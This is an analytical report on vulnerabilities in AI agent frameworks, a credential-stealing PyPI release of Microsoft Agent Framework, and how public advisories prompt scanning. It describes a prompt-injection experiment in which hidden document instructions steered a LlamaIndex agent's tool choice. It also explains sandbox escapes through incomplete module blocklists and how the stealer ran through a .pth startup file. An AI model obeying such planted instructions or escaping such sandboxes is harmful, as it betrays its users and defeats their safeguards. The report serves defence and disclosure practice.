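| Google ADK | Development service that ran code without a login | Partly fixed, no CVE, $3,133.70 |

*Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) gives a total of $17,133.70 in bounties. The three payments in the table add up to that amount, so if the total is complete, the other reports earned no bounty.

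According to Tal, most of the fixes were simple, such as adding a missing check or correcting a calculation. Microsoft went further and reworked how its framework stores and reloads data. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), an essay on the talk, reports that Microsoft issued no CVE because the framework was not yet generally available. The limited availability is a fair reason to assume that few companies were exposed, but anyone who kept an early version has no public notice to search for.

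### What the code showed and what took a run

LangGraph saves an agent's state at each step, so that the agent can resume later or a developer can inspect its history. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) shows two flaws in LangGraph that were visible in a few lines of code. LangGraph pasted a caller's text directly into a database query, and its code for reloading saved state could call any Python function named in the data.

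Porat and Tal showed that the two flaws could be combined to let someone who could only search an agent's history run commands on the server. Someone reading the code could have reported them as separate problems, but the combination was far more urgent than the unsafe loading alone, which an attacker could use only after finding a way to plant false data.

The attack also required the application to let users control the search filter and to store its history in SQLite or Redis, two of the available databases. Tal told Claroty that a flaw in a framework affects every agent built on it, with no preconditions. That claim is too strong for LangGraph.

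LangChain's developers, who also maintain LangGraph, received the reports on 19 November 2025. They fixed the SQLite injection in 21 days, which stopped the demonstrated attack. They fixed the Redis injection in 93 days and the unsafe loading in 106. Porat published the technical account 14 weeks after the last fix.

Porat also found places where LangGraph pasted numbers into queries. Python doesn't enforce type declarations when a program runs, so declaring these values as whole numbers doesn't stop someone from slipping text into them, though a reader of the code may well assume it does. LangChain's developers changed these queries too, as a precaution.

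CrewAI is a better example of a guard that is in the code but may not protect anything. Its code interpreter was supposed to run Python inside a Docker container. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), a notice from a US center that coordinates disclosures, explains that the tool switched to a weaker sandbox when it couldn't reach Docker. The sandbox's list of forbidden modules was incomplete, so code could escape.

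Someone reading the source can find the Docker check, the fallback and the list. A server is protected only while Docker is running, so a test on a machine where Docker works will pass. To test the fallback, the tester has to stop Docker and try again. CrewAI replied that its tool checked for Docker before every execution. That may well be true, but when Docker wasn't running, the tool switched to the fallback without warning.

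Another CrewAI flaw was in a third-party library. CrewAI's developers called one of its functions to extract text from PDFs, and according to Tal they probably didn't realize that it also processed images, fonts and compressed data. The vulnerable parser dated from about 2005. The call looks harmless in CrewAI's own source, so someone would have to read the library's code or test the function with malicious files to find the flaw.

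### One check, several entrances

Christopher Lusk, a newcomer to security research with a background in containers and Linux, spent a month auditing nine frameworks and filed 18 reports. *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (Lusk, 2025) dates the work to April 2025. Lusk probably meant 2026, because the audit includes OpenClaw, an agent program that did not have that name in 2025.

Lusk's method starts from the checks a project already has. Suppose a visual editor blocks users from saving a workflow that fetches an address inside the company's network. A user may also be able to import the workflow from a file or send it to the program's API, the interface for other software. If only the editor checks the address, the user can bypass the check in either of these ways.

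For each project, Lusk:

1. mapped the entrances and the code that finally carries out a request;
2. took each security check and looked for it at every entrance that handles the same data;
3. sent input past the editor, directly to the API or the execution engine, to see whether the software accepted it;
4. reproduced each finding at least three times and built a demonstration for the maintainers;
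5. reported each finding separately and privately.

The second step needs only the source code and produces a list of missing checks. The third step shows whether the software accepts the input, since a login or later check may still stop it. Lusk found the same gap in several frameworks written in different languages, but doesn't report how many suspected gaps turned out to be harmless in the third step.

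When Lusk published, maintainers had accepted and patched six of the 18 reports and closed two as disputed or intended behavior. Another seven were still within their disclosure period, which leaves three unexplained. OpenClaw's maintainers patched three findings within hours.

Lusk withheld the technical details of findings still under disclosure and promised to add them as the embargoes expire. The most common problem was server-side request forgery, followed by lists of blocked credentials that covered some file locations but not others. Describing the problems in general terms shows other maintainers what to look for without pointing attackers to a particular unpatched project.

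CrewAI was one of two projects in which Lusk found nothing. Yet two of the four CrewAI flaws in CERT/CC's notice are missing checks on file paths and web addresses, which Lusk's method should catch. Lusk may have examined a different version or missed them. CrewAI's eventual fix follows the same logic as the audit. The developers wrote one central check for paths and one for addresses, then applied them in more than 20 tools.

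The other clean project was IronClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw in the programming language Rust. Lusk credits Rust with avoiding the whole class of flaws found in the original. Rust prevents many memory errors, but a programmer can forget to check an address in any language. The IronClaw team may also have learned from OpenClaw's mistakes, and one pair of projects isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

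Lusk also ran an experiment that shows how little one may learn about a model's behavior from reading the code. An agent built with LlamaIndex could search a set of documents that were all harmless except one, which contained hidden instructions about which tool to use. When the agent received the raw text, explicit instructions led it to the wrong tool in 50 to 83 percent of trials. When LlamaIndex summarized the documents first, the hidden instructions had no measurable effect.

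Both versions contain a data path from the document to the agent, so a tracing tool could reasonably flag both. Lusk saw the difference only by running them. The result is still weak evidence that summaries protect an agent, because the experiment used one local model and an attacker could write instructions meant to survive the summary.

### Reproducing a flaw before reporting it

In *rust-in-peace*, Sergey Gordeychik (2026) argues for requiring that a flaw be demonstrated before it is reported to maintainers. The post, sent to the public oss-security mailing list on 6 August, describes an AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source Rust software. Gordeychik discarded or downgraded any candidate flaw that couldn't be demonstrated in the real library or an application that uses it.

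The search produced 63 findings confirmed by a working demonstration, 71 reports to maintainers and 33 fixes "merged or otherwise resolved". Most of the named targets are general software, such as image-processing code in the Chromium browser project and the text-shaping code behind HarfBuzz and Google Fonts. Six findings were in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The confirmed flaws include ordinary logic errors, another reason to doubt that Rust alone explains IronClaw's clean result.

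The 33 resolved reports are 46 percent of the 71, but this isn't an acceptance rate, because maintainers may still be working on others. The figures also don't prove that demonstrations caused the fixes, since Gordeychik had no comparison group of undemonstrated reports. The main argument for the rule is that it moves work from maintainers to researchers. If a researcher sends 100 unchecked findings, the maintainers have to investigate all 100. A researcher who tests them first can weed out the false alarms and give the maintainers demonstrations they can run.

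AI has also made this testing cheaper and faster. Gordeychik estimates that a fuzzing setup or an AI review now takes a few dollars and an evening, but would have taken real engineering time two years ago. Researchers therefore have less excuse for leaving the first check to a volunteer.

The rule means some real flaws will go unreported. Race conditions, which Lusk's audit also found, depend on the exact timing of two operations. If such a flaw appears once in 200 runs on average, a tester has a 61 percent chance of missing it in 100 runs (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), and meeting Lusk's standard of three reproductions would take about 600 runs on average. Other flaws may need an expensive cloud setup or a combination of settings that the researcher never thinks to try.

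Porat ran into a related limit with LangChain's core library. Cyata confirmed that the flaw could expose secrets, and that it could lead to code execution if the application later used the rebuilt object in a particular way. Porat also suspected a direct route to code execution but couldn't confirm one. The public account includes this as a suspicion, with a request for leads from other researchers.

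That seems the right way to treat a serious possibility that is hard to test. The researcher can report what works, mark the rest as unconfirmed and describe what they tried. If researchers could report only what they had reproduced, a maintainer might never hear about the suspected route, though in this case the confirmed effects were enough to prompt a fix. The same exception can't cover all of a scanner's thousands of raw matches, because nobody has tried to reproduce them.

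### When the vendor disagrees

A demonstration can show what software does without settling whether it should do it. Google's ADK includes a development assistant that can write files. Callahan reports that Porat and Tal found that anyone who could reach the assistant's web interface could run code, because it required no login by default. The interface also didn't appear in ADK's list of applications, so a developer might not know it was there.

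Google initially refused to call this a bug. It later made changes, which Callahan describes as a partial fix, and paid the bounty. *The Runtime Is the Bug* treats this sequence of events with some caution because its author found no Google advisory confirming it.

The accounts don't give Google's reasons, but one defense is obvious. A developer running the kit on a laptop can already write files and run code there. If nobody else can reach the assistant, it gives an attacker no new access, so under a threat model that covers only this use, the missing login is a convenience.

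But Google also supplied a command that deployed an agent to its cloud service and made the same interface public. A stranger who reached it could obtain the keys and cloud credentials available to the program. The assistant's code is the same as on the laptop, but in the cloud it gives someone without an account control of another person's agent. Porat and Tal have the better argument because Google's own command created this exposure.

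Google has since accepted similar problems in the kit as vulnerabilities. Google Cloud's *Remote Code Execution in Google Agent Development Kit (ADK)* (2026), a CVE record from April, covers a missing login that let strangers run code remotely. Its upgrade advice also applies to people who use the kit's web tool on their own computers. In September, Google Cloud's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026) rated another flaw in that tool 10, the maximum severity. The cause was an incomplete list of forbidden modules, much like the one in CrewAI's sandbox. Neither record mentions Check Point, so these may be separate flaws.

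CrewAI moved in the same direction. Its developers first answered that the fallback to a weaker sandbox was documented and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available, though they conceded that users might expect code to keep running in Docker. By May 2026 they had removed the code interpreter and were telling users to run code in an external sandbox.

LangGraph's maintainers closed one of Lusk's reports as "by design". Lusk disagreed at first but later accepted that a documented gap can be a legitimate choice. Lusk never reported the LlamaIndex result as a vulnerability, because that project's policy excludes prompt injection. Writing a threat model before the scan can prevent disputes between researchers and maintainers like the one over LangGraph.

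### Testing on other people's servers

Researchers can test most framework flaws without touching anyone else's computer. They install the vulnerable version, fill it with invented data and attack it. If the test deletes a file or crashes the server, only they are affected. They can even test Google's cloud command this way, using an agent in their own account and following the provider's rules for testing.

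Before sending the same request to someone else's server, a researcher needs the owner's consent, either directly or through a bounty program that names the systems open to testing and the methods allowed. Check Point warns that self-hosted LangGraph comes without a built-in login, so some owners have probably left their servers open by accident, but that doesn't give a researcher permission to run code on them. An unauthorized test could expose customers' conversations or interrupt a business, and in many countries it would be a crime.

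Cloudflare Workers runs code from many customers on the same machines and is supposed to keep them apart, but Tal told Claroty that the Cloudflare flaws let one customer read another's secrets. A careless test on the live service could therefore expose the secrets of a company that hadn't agreed to the test. Cloudflare also distributes the underlying software for people to run themselves, so a researcher can instead create two fake customers on a private machine and check whether one can read the other's data.

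Cloudflare rated two of the findings critical and paid bounties, but issued no CVE or advisory, citing project policy. It can install the fix on every machine in its own service, but people who host the software themselves have to install it on their own. Tal pointed out that someone who had stayed on a January version would get no notice to move to the fixed release from June.

A private copy also can't show how a company has set up its hosted service. Porat's LangGraph attack worked with SQLite, but LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. An outsider who had tested only the SQLite version would have had to ask LangChain which database its service used before saying whether the service's customers were at risk.

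## Malicious releases of Microsoft Agent Framework

Porat and Tal's reports on Microsoft Agent Framework and its rivals concerned developers' mistakes. On 17 November 2026, somebody attacked Microsoft's framework by uploading two credential-stealing releases to PyPI, the public store from which Python developers install packages. According to Microsoft, the malicious code was never in the framework's source repository, so even a perfect scan of the repository would have missed it.

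### Thirty-nine minutes on PyPI

The attacker published malicious versions of `agent-framework`, a metapackage that mainly installs the framework's other packages. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz, puts the package's downloads at about 41,000 a week. The latest genuine version, 1.26.0, was released on 12 November. The attacker numbered the malicious versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, so anyone who requested the newest release while they were available got one of them.

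Endor Labs, the security company that published *agent-framework compromised*, detected both malicious releases within three minutes. The removal times below come from KIberblick's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026), a German news report. Other accounts put the final removal a few minutes later.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker uploads 1.26.1 |
| By 20:38 | Endor Labs detects it |
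| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.1 |
| 21:08 | The attacker uploads 1.26.2 |
| By 21:11 | Endor Labs detects it |
| 21:16 | PyPI blocks 1.26.2 |
| 22:03 | Wiz publishes its warning |

The two releases were available for about 39 minutes in total. At the package's average rate of four downloads a minute, that would mean about 160 downloads. Some of those would have been of older versions, and others would have come from security companies' scanners. The number of infections is unknown.

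The stolen data went to webhook.site, a free service for testing web requests, and Read reports that the attacker's inbox captured at most 50 requests. There may have been fewer victims than requests, because the code ran every time Python started and one machine could send several. But a single request from a build server could contain enough passwords and keys to break into a company's cloud account.

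### What the code stole

Nobody had to use the framework for the attack to work. Python checks for files ending in `.pth` whenever it starts and runs any line in them that begins with `import`. In version 1.26.1, the attacker added a file with this one line:

```python
import agent_framework_meta
```

The harmless-looking line loaded a module that started the credential stealer. The attacker named the stealer's file `_telemetry.py`, as if it collected ordinary usage data. The releases also installed the genuine core of version 1.26.0, so applications kept working and their owners had no reason to investigate.

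The stealer searched for:

- environment variables with names containing words such as TOKEN, PASSWORD or OPENAI, including those of up to 300 other running processes;
- up to 60 files that might hold credentials for Azure, Git, Docker, Hugging Face and other services;
- temporary identity tokens, which Azure gives to programs so that they don't need a stored password.

In version 1.26.2, the attacker renamed the files, raised the limit to 80 and added the identity tokens that GitHub gives to automated build jobs. These tokens can give access to an Azure account if its owner has configured it to trust the job.

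KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, which collects several companies' analyses, reports that the stealer's request for an Azure DevOps token was malformed and would have failed. No analysis it cites confirmed that the stealer obtained any new token, but existing passwords and keys were still exposed.

### How the attacker got permission to publish

Microsoft has not explained how the attacker could publish under its name. Its main public statement, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), appeared on 25 November and says only that the uploads were unauthorized.

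SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) mentions a maintainer account created the same day. Someone who already controlled the project may have added it, which would suggest an earlier break-in, but this is a guess. The Register suggested that the attacker had taken over an administrator's GitHub account, but KBY Technologies found no one else who confirmed this.

The second upload came two minutes after PyPI quarantined the first, so removing a bad release had not removed the attacker's access.

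Another Microsoft package had been attacked in a similar way in May. StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, reported three malicious versions of `durabletask`, which programs use to run long tasks on Azure. The attacker used the real publishing credentials to upload the files directly to PyPI, bypassing Microsoft's build system. Wiz has not linked the two attacks.

### What the repository contained

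On the evening of the attack, Read found no malicious code on the repository's main branch and no tag (a label that marks the source code for a release) for version 1.26.1. Taylor later confirmed that the malicious code was in the packages, "not in the repository itself".

This is good evidence, but outsiders could no longer check it easily because Microsoft took the repository offline during its investigation and had not restored it by 25 November. Anyone with a copy could still read the earlier code, but couldn't learn from it what Microsoft was investigating.

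Someone scanning the repository that evening could have examined the genuine source code, its listed dependencies and probably Microsoft's usual release scripts. They could not have found the stealer, the stolen access or the new maintainer account. They could have noticed that version 1.26.1 had no tag, but only if they had also seen that version on PyPI.

Scanning the package with AgentFlow might not have exposed the stealer, because AgentFlow looks for routes from a prompt to a sensitive tool, and the stealer involves neither. A scanner for malicious packages looks for signs such as a new startup file or code that collects passwords and sends them to an unfamiliar address.

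### From source code to running software

Uploading to PyPI is one of several steps between a developer's code and a running agent program, and a repository scan leaves something unchecked at each step.

| Step | What happens | What a repository scan leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | A change enters the repository | Whether the account's owner made it, and any branches or later changes outside the scan |
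| Build | A server turns the source into release files | The server, the tools it downloads and the files it generates |
| Package | Somebody uploads the files | Whether they match the source, and who else can upload |
| Installation | An installer chooses a version and downloads it | Which version each user gets, including old copies in a cache |
| Configuration | A developer chooses tools, logins and permissions | Settings outside the framework's repository |
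| Deployment | The program runs on a laptop, build server or cloud machine | Which credentials it can reach and who can connect to it |

A repository scan can catch an attack at the commit step. On 5 June 2026, an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to push a malicious change to the public repository for `durabletask`. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, explains that the change added configuration files that start a credential stealer as soon as someone opens the project in VS Code or any of several AI coding tools, including Cursor and Claude Code. A scan could have found these files, but a scanner that read only Python code would have skipped them. Someone who opened the repository in one of those programs to check it for flaws could have triggered the attack.

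Whether a project could install the malicious versions depended on the version requirement its own developers had set. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives `agent-framework>=1.26` as an example of a requirement that allowed them. A project that required exactly `agent-framework==1.26.0` was safe. Build systems were especially exposed because they often install all dependencies from scratch for each job.

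Configuration and deployment then determined how much the attacker could steal. There might be little of value on a laptop with no cloud logins, but the same package could expose far more in a build job with permission to change a company's servers.

### Comparing the package with its source

The most direct remedy is to compare a release with the code it supposedly came from. For 1.26.1, a comparison with the clean version would have included these differences:

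```text
added      agent_framework_meta.pth
added      agent_framework_meta/_telemetry.py
changed    agent_framework_meta/__init__.py
```

A metapackage has very little reason to run anything when Python starts, so the first line alone should have prompted somebody to investigate. The release was also incomplete because the attacker uploaded only the ready-to-install file, without the source archive and matching version of the core package that Microsoft normally publishes with it.

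Most comparisons are harder because compilers turn source code into machine code that people can't easily read, and two builds of the same source may differ in harmless ways. Developers can make builds reproducible, so that the same source always gives an identical file, but this takes work. Many projects also include generated files in their releases that are not in their repositories.

In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used by most Linux systems. After spending about two years earning the main maintainer's trust, the attacker released two versions that could give the holder of a secret key control of some servers. The harmful code was in the repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive. XZ's archives always contained build files that weren't in the repository, so one more didn't stand out.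 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins had become about half a second slower.

A comparison also can't catch malicious code that the attacker adds to the repository before making a normal release, because the release and the repository will match.

### Signed build records

A build record lists the repository, commit and build process that produced a file, along with the file's hash, a short value calculated from its contents. The build service signs the record. Before installing the file, a user's software can check that the signature is valid, the file matches the hash and the repository is the expected one.

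Requiring a record signed by Microsoft's build service would work well against an attacker who had stolen only a password for uploading packages. The attacker could build a malicious file on their own computer, but couldn't get the build service to sign a record for it. This protection only works if the installer rejects files without a valid record. Otherwise, the attacker can leave the record out.

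Attackers can also target build records. Microsoft (2026) describes malware that spread through Red Hat packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It stole secrets from build servers, then published more infected packages with forged build records. An installer can reject a crude forgery by checking its signature, but an attacker who controls the real build server may be able to get a genuine signature.

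A record also doesn't show that the code is safe. The XZ attacker was an authorized maintainer and could have put the activating script through an official build. The record would have correctly identified where the backdoor came from, which might have made it easier to find but wouldn't have stopped anyone from installing it.

### Scanning releases as they appear

Security companies scan new packages on PyPI because they can't rely on the repository. Endor Labs detected version 1.26.1 in three minutes, but it stayed available for another 28 minutes. Detection protects a security company's customers if their software blocks the package. Everyone else has to wait for PyPI to act or for a public warning.

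Such scans can also miss malicious releases. Read warns that a search for the file names in 1.26.1 would not find 1.26.2, which the attacker had repacked in about half an hour. Attackers can test a package against public scanners before uploading it.

Users can give the scanners more time by refusing to install very new releases. A one-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions without anyone having to recognize the malicious code. It would also delay fixes for serious vulnerabilities by a day, so users need a way to make exceptions.

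### A result applies to one version

If a researcher had examined the 1.26.0 package on 16 November and found nothing malicious, that result would still be correct today. But a developer who took it to mean that Microsoft Agent Framework was safe, and installed the newest version the following evening, could have had every credential on the machine stolen.

Taylor says the framework's other Python packages and its .NET packages were not affected, so "Microsoft Agent Framework was compromised" is too broad. A useful result includes the package name, version and file hash. Recording the commit, as Cui did, identifies the source code but not what somebody later uploaded to PyPI.

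An old scan result can also become incomplete even if the code hasn't changed, because researchers may discover a new type of attack or a flaw in a dependency. A date on the result helps readers judge whether to run the scan again.

### Why the warning had to be public

Private reporting suits an ordinary vulnerability because attackers may not know about it yet. Keeping a malicious release secret protects only the attacker, who already knows about it, while more people may install it.

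Whoever finds a malicious release should report it first to PyPI, which can block it for everyone. Contacting the maintainers is also worthwhile, but the attacker may control one of their accounts and could read or dismiss the report. A public warning should follow at once, even if nobody yet knows how the attacker got in.

Wiz published its warning 47 minutes after PyPI blocked the second release. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) followed an hour later, and Kovacs (2026), *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, covered the story in the trade press the next morning. The warnings were still urgent after the releases were gone, because deleting a package from PyPI doesn't delete installed copies or make stolen passwords safe again.

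Taylor tells affected users to treat the whole machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean copy. Uninstalling the package is risky because, according to an analysis that KBY Technologies cites, the uninstaller runs on Python, so starting it runs the stealer again.

This advice is clear and useful, but it came eight days after the attack. Microsoft may have good reasons to withhold how the attacker got in while it investigates. Those reasons don't apply to the two version numbers and the instruction to replace credentials, which outside companies published on the evening of the attack.

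## What public advisories reveal and what they set off

Developers who want to know whether a framework is safe often look up its published vulnerabilities. By that measure, PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of agents, did badly in the first half of 2026. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* analyzed 1,352 advisories for Python packages in GitHub's database from January to June. PraisonAI's three packages accounted for 120 of them, compared with six for LangChain and its sister packages. Of PraisonAI's 120, 38 were published on a single day, 18 June.

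Costa writes for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database, but used public data and excluded advisories that GitHub had withdrawn. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for PraisonAI in pypi* roughly supports Costa's figure of 76 for the main package, `praisonai`. It held 67 records in late July and omits at least one well-known flaw. The figure of six for LangChain comes only from Costa's count.

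PraisonAI has 20 times as many public advisories as LangChain, but it may not have 20 times as many flaws. Researchers may have searched PraisonAI harder or split one problem into several advisories, and LangChain's maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing them.

### More flaws or more searching

PraisonAI does have a recurring weakness. It includes many small servers that let other programs start an agent, and several required no login by default. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonai package* describes this problem in the servers for background jobs, calls and packaged workflows. LangChain's core is a library that developers call from their own programs, so it offers fewer chances for this mistake.

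There is also good evidence of unusually close scrutiny. Several advisories trace an attacker's input from one numbered line of code to the next, in the same style. Costa takes this as a sign of a systematic audit but can't tell whether the researchers used AI. Some of the flaws were also old. According to OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), one server with its login switched off had been in more than 300 releases. A sudden rise in advisories for old code most likely means that people have started looking for flaws in it.

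Advisories can guide the search for more flaws. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3517*, a researcher checks a new PraisonAI flaw against 51 earlier advisories to show that it isn't a duplicate. Someone who reads that many advisories also learns where to look for similar mistakes.

The flaws described in the 38 advisories of 18 June were probably found over more than one day. The maintainers may have released the advisories together, or GitHub's reviewers may have cleared a backlog.

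### How one mistake becomes several advisories

PraisonAI could load and run a file of Python tools that an attacker had supplied. The maintainers restricted this in one part of the code after another, and researchers kept finding parts they had missed:

| Advisory | Fixed in | Part of the code |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40156 | 4.5.128 | Tool loader |
| CVE-2026-40287 | 4.5.139 | Tool loader and call server |
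| CVE-2026-44334 | 4.6.32 | Templates |
| A later report | Not fixed when reported | Agent generator |

A simple count gives four vulnerabilities, but they could also be called one mistake that took four attempts to fix. At least nine of the 67 records in Ecosyste.ms' listing concern an incomplete fix or similar code that a fix had missed. Counting advisories can also understate the number of flaws, since one advisory covers 52 places where nine database connectors put unchecked text into a query.

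Researchers also disagree about what deserves an advisory. GitHub rated those database queries as a high-severity vulnerability. The AI PatchLab scan in elfrost's *MervinPraison/PraisonAI* (2026), which filtered 489 findings down to five, flagged the same coding pattern 244 times. elfrost judged that no remote attacker could exploit any of these findings at the time and treated them all as a matter of good practice. The maintainers may have added checks before the scan, but a different threshold would be enough to explain the difference.

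Duplicate advisories can also inflate counts. A page by the security company Corgea shows 100 advisories for PraisonAI, of which 17 have "Duplicate Advisory" in their titles. The other 83 rows contain only 53 different CVE numbers, and three of those appear to refer to the same ignored login setting. Costa counted distinct advisories, so duplicates shouldn't have inflated the 120 much.

The number of CVEs also depends on when they are counted. Costa found no CVE number for 20 percent of advisories about AI software, compared with 10 percent for other packages. vuln.today, which collects vulnerability records, dates some of PraisonAI's CVE entries to 23 October, although GitHub had published the flaws in June, so a count in July would have missed them. Some of the numbers missing from Costa's data may also have been assigned later.

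All 120 advisories list a fixed version, which shows that the maintainers respond to reports but not that every fix works. In April, GitHub listed version 4.5.128 as the fix for a missing login in AgentOS, one of PraisonAI's servers. GitLab's *GHSA-892r-p3jq-jp24* (2026) shows that strangers could still start agents in that version and in 4.6.57, so a user who updated to the listed version in April was still exposed in June.

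A low advisory count can also hide serious flaws. Aikido (2025) reported that PraisonAI's version 2.2.37 had fixed several critical problems, including command injection and unsafe file paths, before any public disclosure or CVE. If LangChain's maintainers had also quietly fixed flaws, its six advisories would not include them.

A few checks would help to separate these explanations:

- Grouping both projects' advisories by underlying mistake would remove much of the difference in counting.
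- Comparing each project's release history with its advisories would show how often its maintainers fixed flaws quietly.
- Having one team spend the same number of hours on both projects, with the same definition of a vulnerability, would separate flawed code from heavy searching.

Porat and Tal's audit included LangChain but not PraisonAI, so it can't provide that last comparison. For now, the gap of 120 to six is better evidence of how much researchers have examined each framework than of which one is safer.

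### What 295 advisories leave out

A larger sample should depend less on the quirks of one project. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages, then read each package's documentation to see whether it had much to do with language models:

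| Type of package | Packages | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Built around a language model | 84 | 226 |
| Often used alongside one, such as a vector database | 16 | 34 |
| Unrelated | 33 | 35 |

The keyword search alone would therefore have overstated the number of relevant advisories, since 12 percent concerned unrelated software.

The researchers randomly sampled 100 of the 260 relevant advisories. Two of them independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. Their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The most common categories were supply chain (44 advisories), excessive agency (20) and prompt injection (18). "Excessive agency" means that a model has more permissions or freedom to act than it needs.

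The supply chain figure is hard to interpret because OWASP's category covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, and almost any flaw in a library is also a flaw in some other program's dependency. Overlaps between categories are more informative. Ten advisories involved both prompt injection and excessive agency, a combination that can let an attacker's text lead a model to do something harmful.

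Shifat and colleagues also looked at the standard labels GitHub attaches to its advisories to classify programming mistakes. They found no new kind of mistake specific to language models. Code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization were the most common, much as in the Black Hat audit of frameworks.

These labels don't show how a model was involved. For example, spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to text-processing programs, had a flaw in its prompt templates that let an attacker run code. GitHub correctly labels the flaw as code injection, but no field records that the attack goes through a prompt template. To find every published flaw that an attacker can trigger through a model, a developer has to read the advisories one by one.

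Advisories also don't record how hard people searched. CVE records have a field for how a flaw was found, but in the PraisonAI record reproduced by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability catalogue, it reads "UNKNOWN". People don't file advisories for searches that find nothing. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that they can study only disclosed vulnerabilities, so their percentages describe what people reported, which may differ from what the software contains.

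Their data ends just before PraisonAI's wave of advisories, which would have changed their results considerably. PraisonAI accounts for 120 of the 347 AI software advisories in Costa's data, or 35 percent. Costa finds that missing logins and permission checks are especially common in AI software, and PraisonAI's many open servers must contribute to that result. Costa still found that monthly AI advisories rose from 16 to 47 when PraisonAI was excluded, but did not repeat the analysis of flaw types without it.

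The difference in severity depends less on PraisonAI. Costa rates 71 percent of AI advisories as high or critical, compared with 45 percent of non-AI advisories. The share is 83 percent for PraisonAI and about 65 percent for the other AI projects.

### A probe within four hours

The PraisonAI server that went through more than 300 releases without a login is also the best-documented example of what can follow an advisory. The flaw, CVE-2026-44338, affected an old server program that PraisonAI still shipped. Its code set `AUTH_ENABLED = False`, so anyone who could reach the server could list its agents or start the workflow its owner had configured.

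The Hacker News (2026) credits Shmulik Cohen with the discovery. A folder name left in the advisory, "scans/variant-hunt", suggests the discovery came from a search for variants of known flaws. Cohen then ran PraisonAI's real server file with a harmless stand-in for the agents and showed that both requests worked without a login.

*CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) describes what happened next. Clark works at Sysdig, a cloud security company that uses internet sensors to measure how quickly attackers react to advisories.

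| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May, 13:35 | The CVE record becomes public and names 4.6.34 as the fixed version |
| 11 May, 13:56 | GitHub publishes its reviewed advisory |
| 11 May, 17:32 | A scanner sends general requests to Sysdig's sensors |
| 11 May, 17:40 | The scanner requests PraisonAI's list of agents |
| 14 May, 14:20 | A threat intelligence feed lists the flaw as exploited |

The targeted request came 3 hours and 44 minutes after GitHub's advisory. The scanner identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0" and sent about 70 requests in each of two passes, looking for several kinds of AI software. It never sent the request that starts a workflow. Clark concludes that the scanner was checking which servers were vulnerable, perhaps for a later attack with other tools.

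This was a probe, and Clark's account contains no evidence that anyone completed an attack. On a real server, the request would have disclosed the agents' names, a small misuse of the flaw. Running the workflow could have been much worse, because it might have spent the owner's money on model calls or used any tool the agents had. Nobody has identified the scanner's operator, who could have been a researcher.

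The distinction disappeared as others repeated the story. Clark's own headline mentions "rapid exploitation", and The Hacker News wrote of attempts to exploit the flaw. The feed KEVIntel, whose entry GCVE reproduces, calls it "Successful Exploitation" with 70 percent confidence. Its only cited evidence is an unnamed public report, possibly Clark's.

The figure of 3 hours and 44 minutes also depends on which event it is measured from. The CVE record had already been public for three days when that interval began, so an attacker who followed CVE records had about 76 hours' notice before the probe. GitHub's automatic alerts use its reviewed advisories, so developers who relied on them learned of the flaw later than attackers could have. This delay was not unique, as Shifat and colleagues cite earlier research on delays in GitHub's review process.

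Updating did not fully fix the problem either. The advisory had described how PraisonAI's deployment tool also left the login off by default. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47393* lists this as a separate vulnerability, fixed only in version 4.6.40. A user who installed 4.6.34 and then generated a new server could still get one that required no login, and attackers could learn where to look from the original advisory.

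### Six months' warning for Flowise users

Flowise, the visual builder of agent programs from the 2024 audit, had a longer quiet period. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), published on 22 September 2025, describes a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Flowise handled users' connection settings unsafely, so anyone with an API token (a key that lets other software use Flowise) could run code on the server. SecurityWeek reports that the developers fixed the flaw that month in version 3.0.6.

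The security company VulnCheck first detected attempts to exploit the flaw in early April 2026, about six and a half months after publication. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that the attempts seemed to come from a single Starlink address and that 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers were reachable online. That figure includes servers that had been updated. VulnCheck saw the attempts on its own sensors, so this doesn't show that anyone broke into a real company's server, and the sensors could have missed earlier attacks.

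Two cases can't show how quickly attackers usually react. A plausible reason for the difference between them is that anyone could copy the PraisonAI request from the advisory and send it to thousands of addresses, whereas a Flowise attacker first needed a token.

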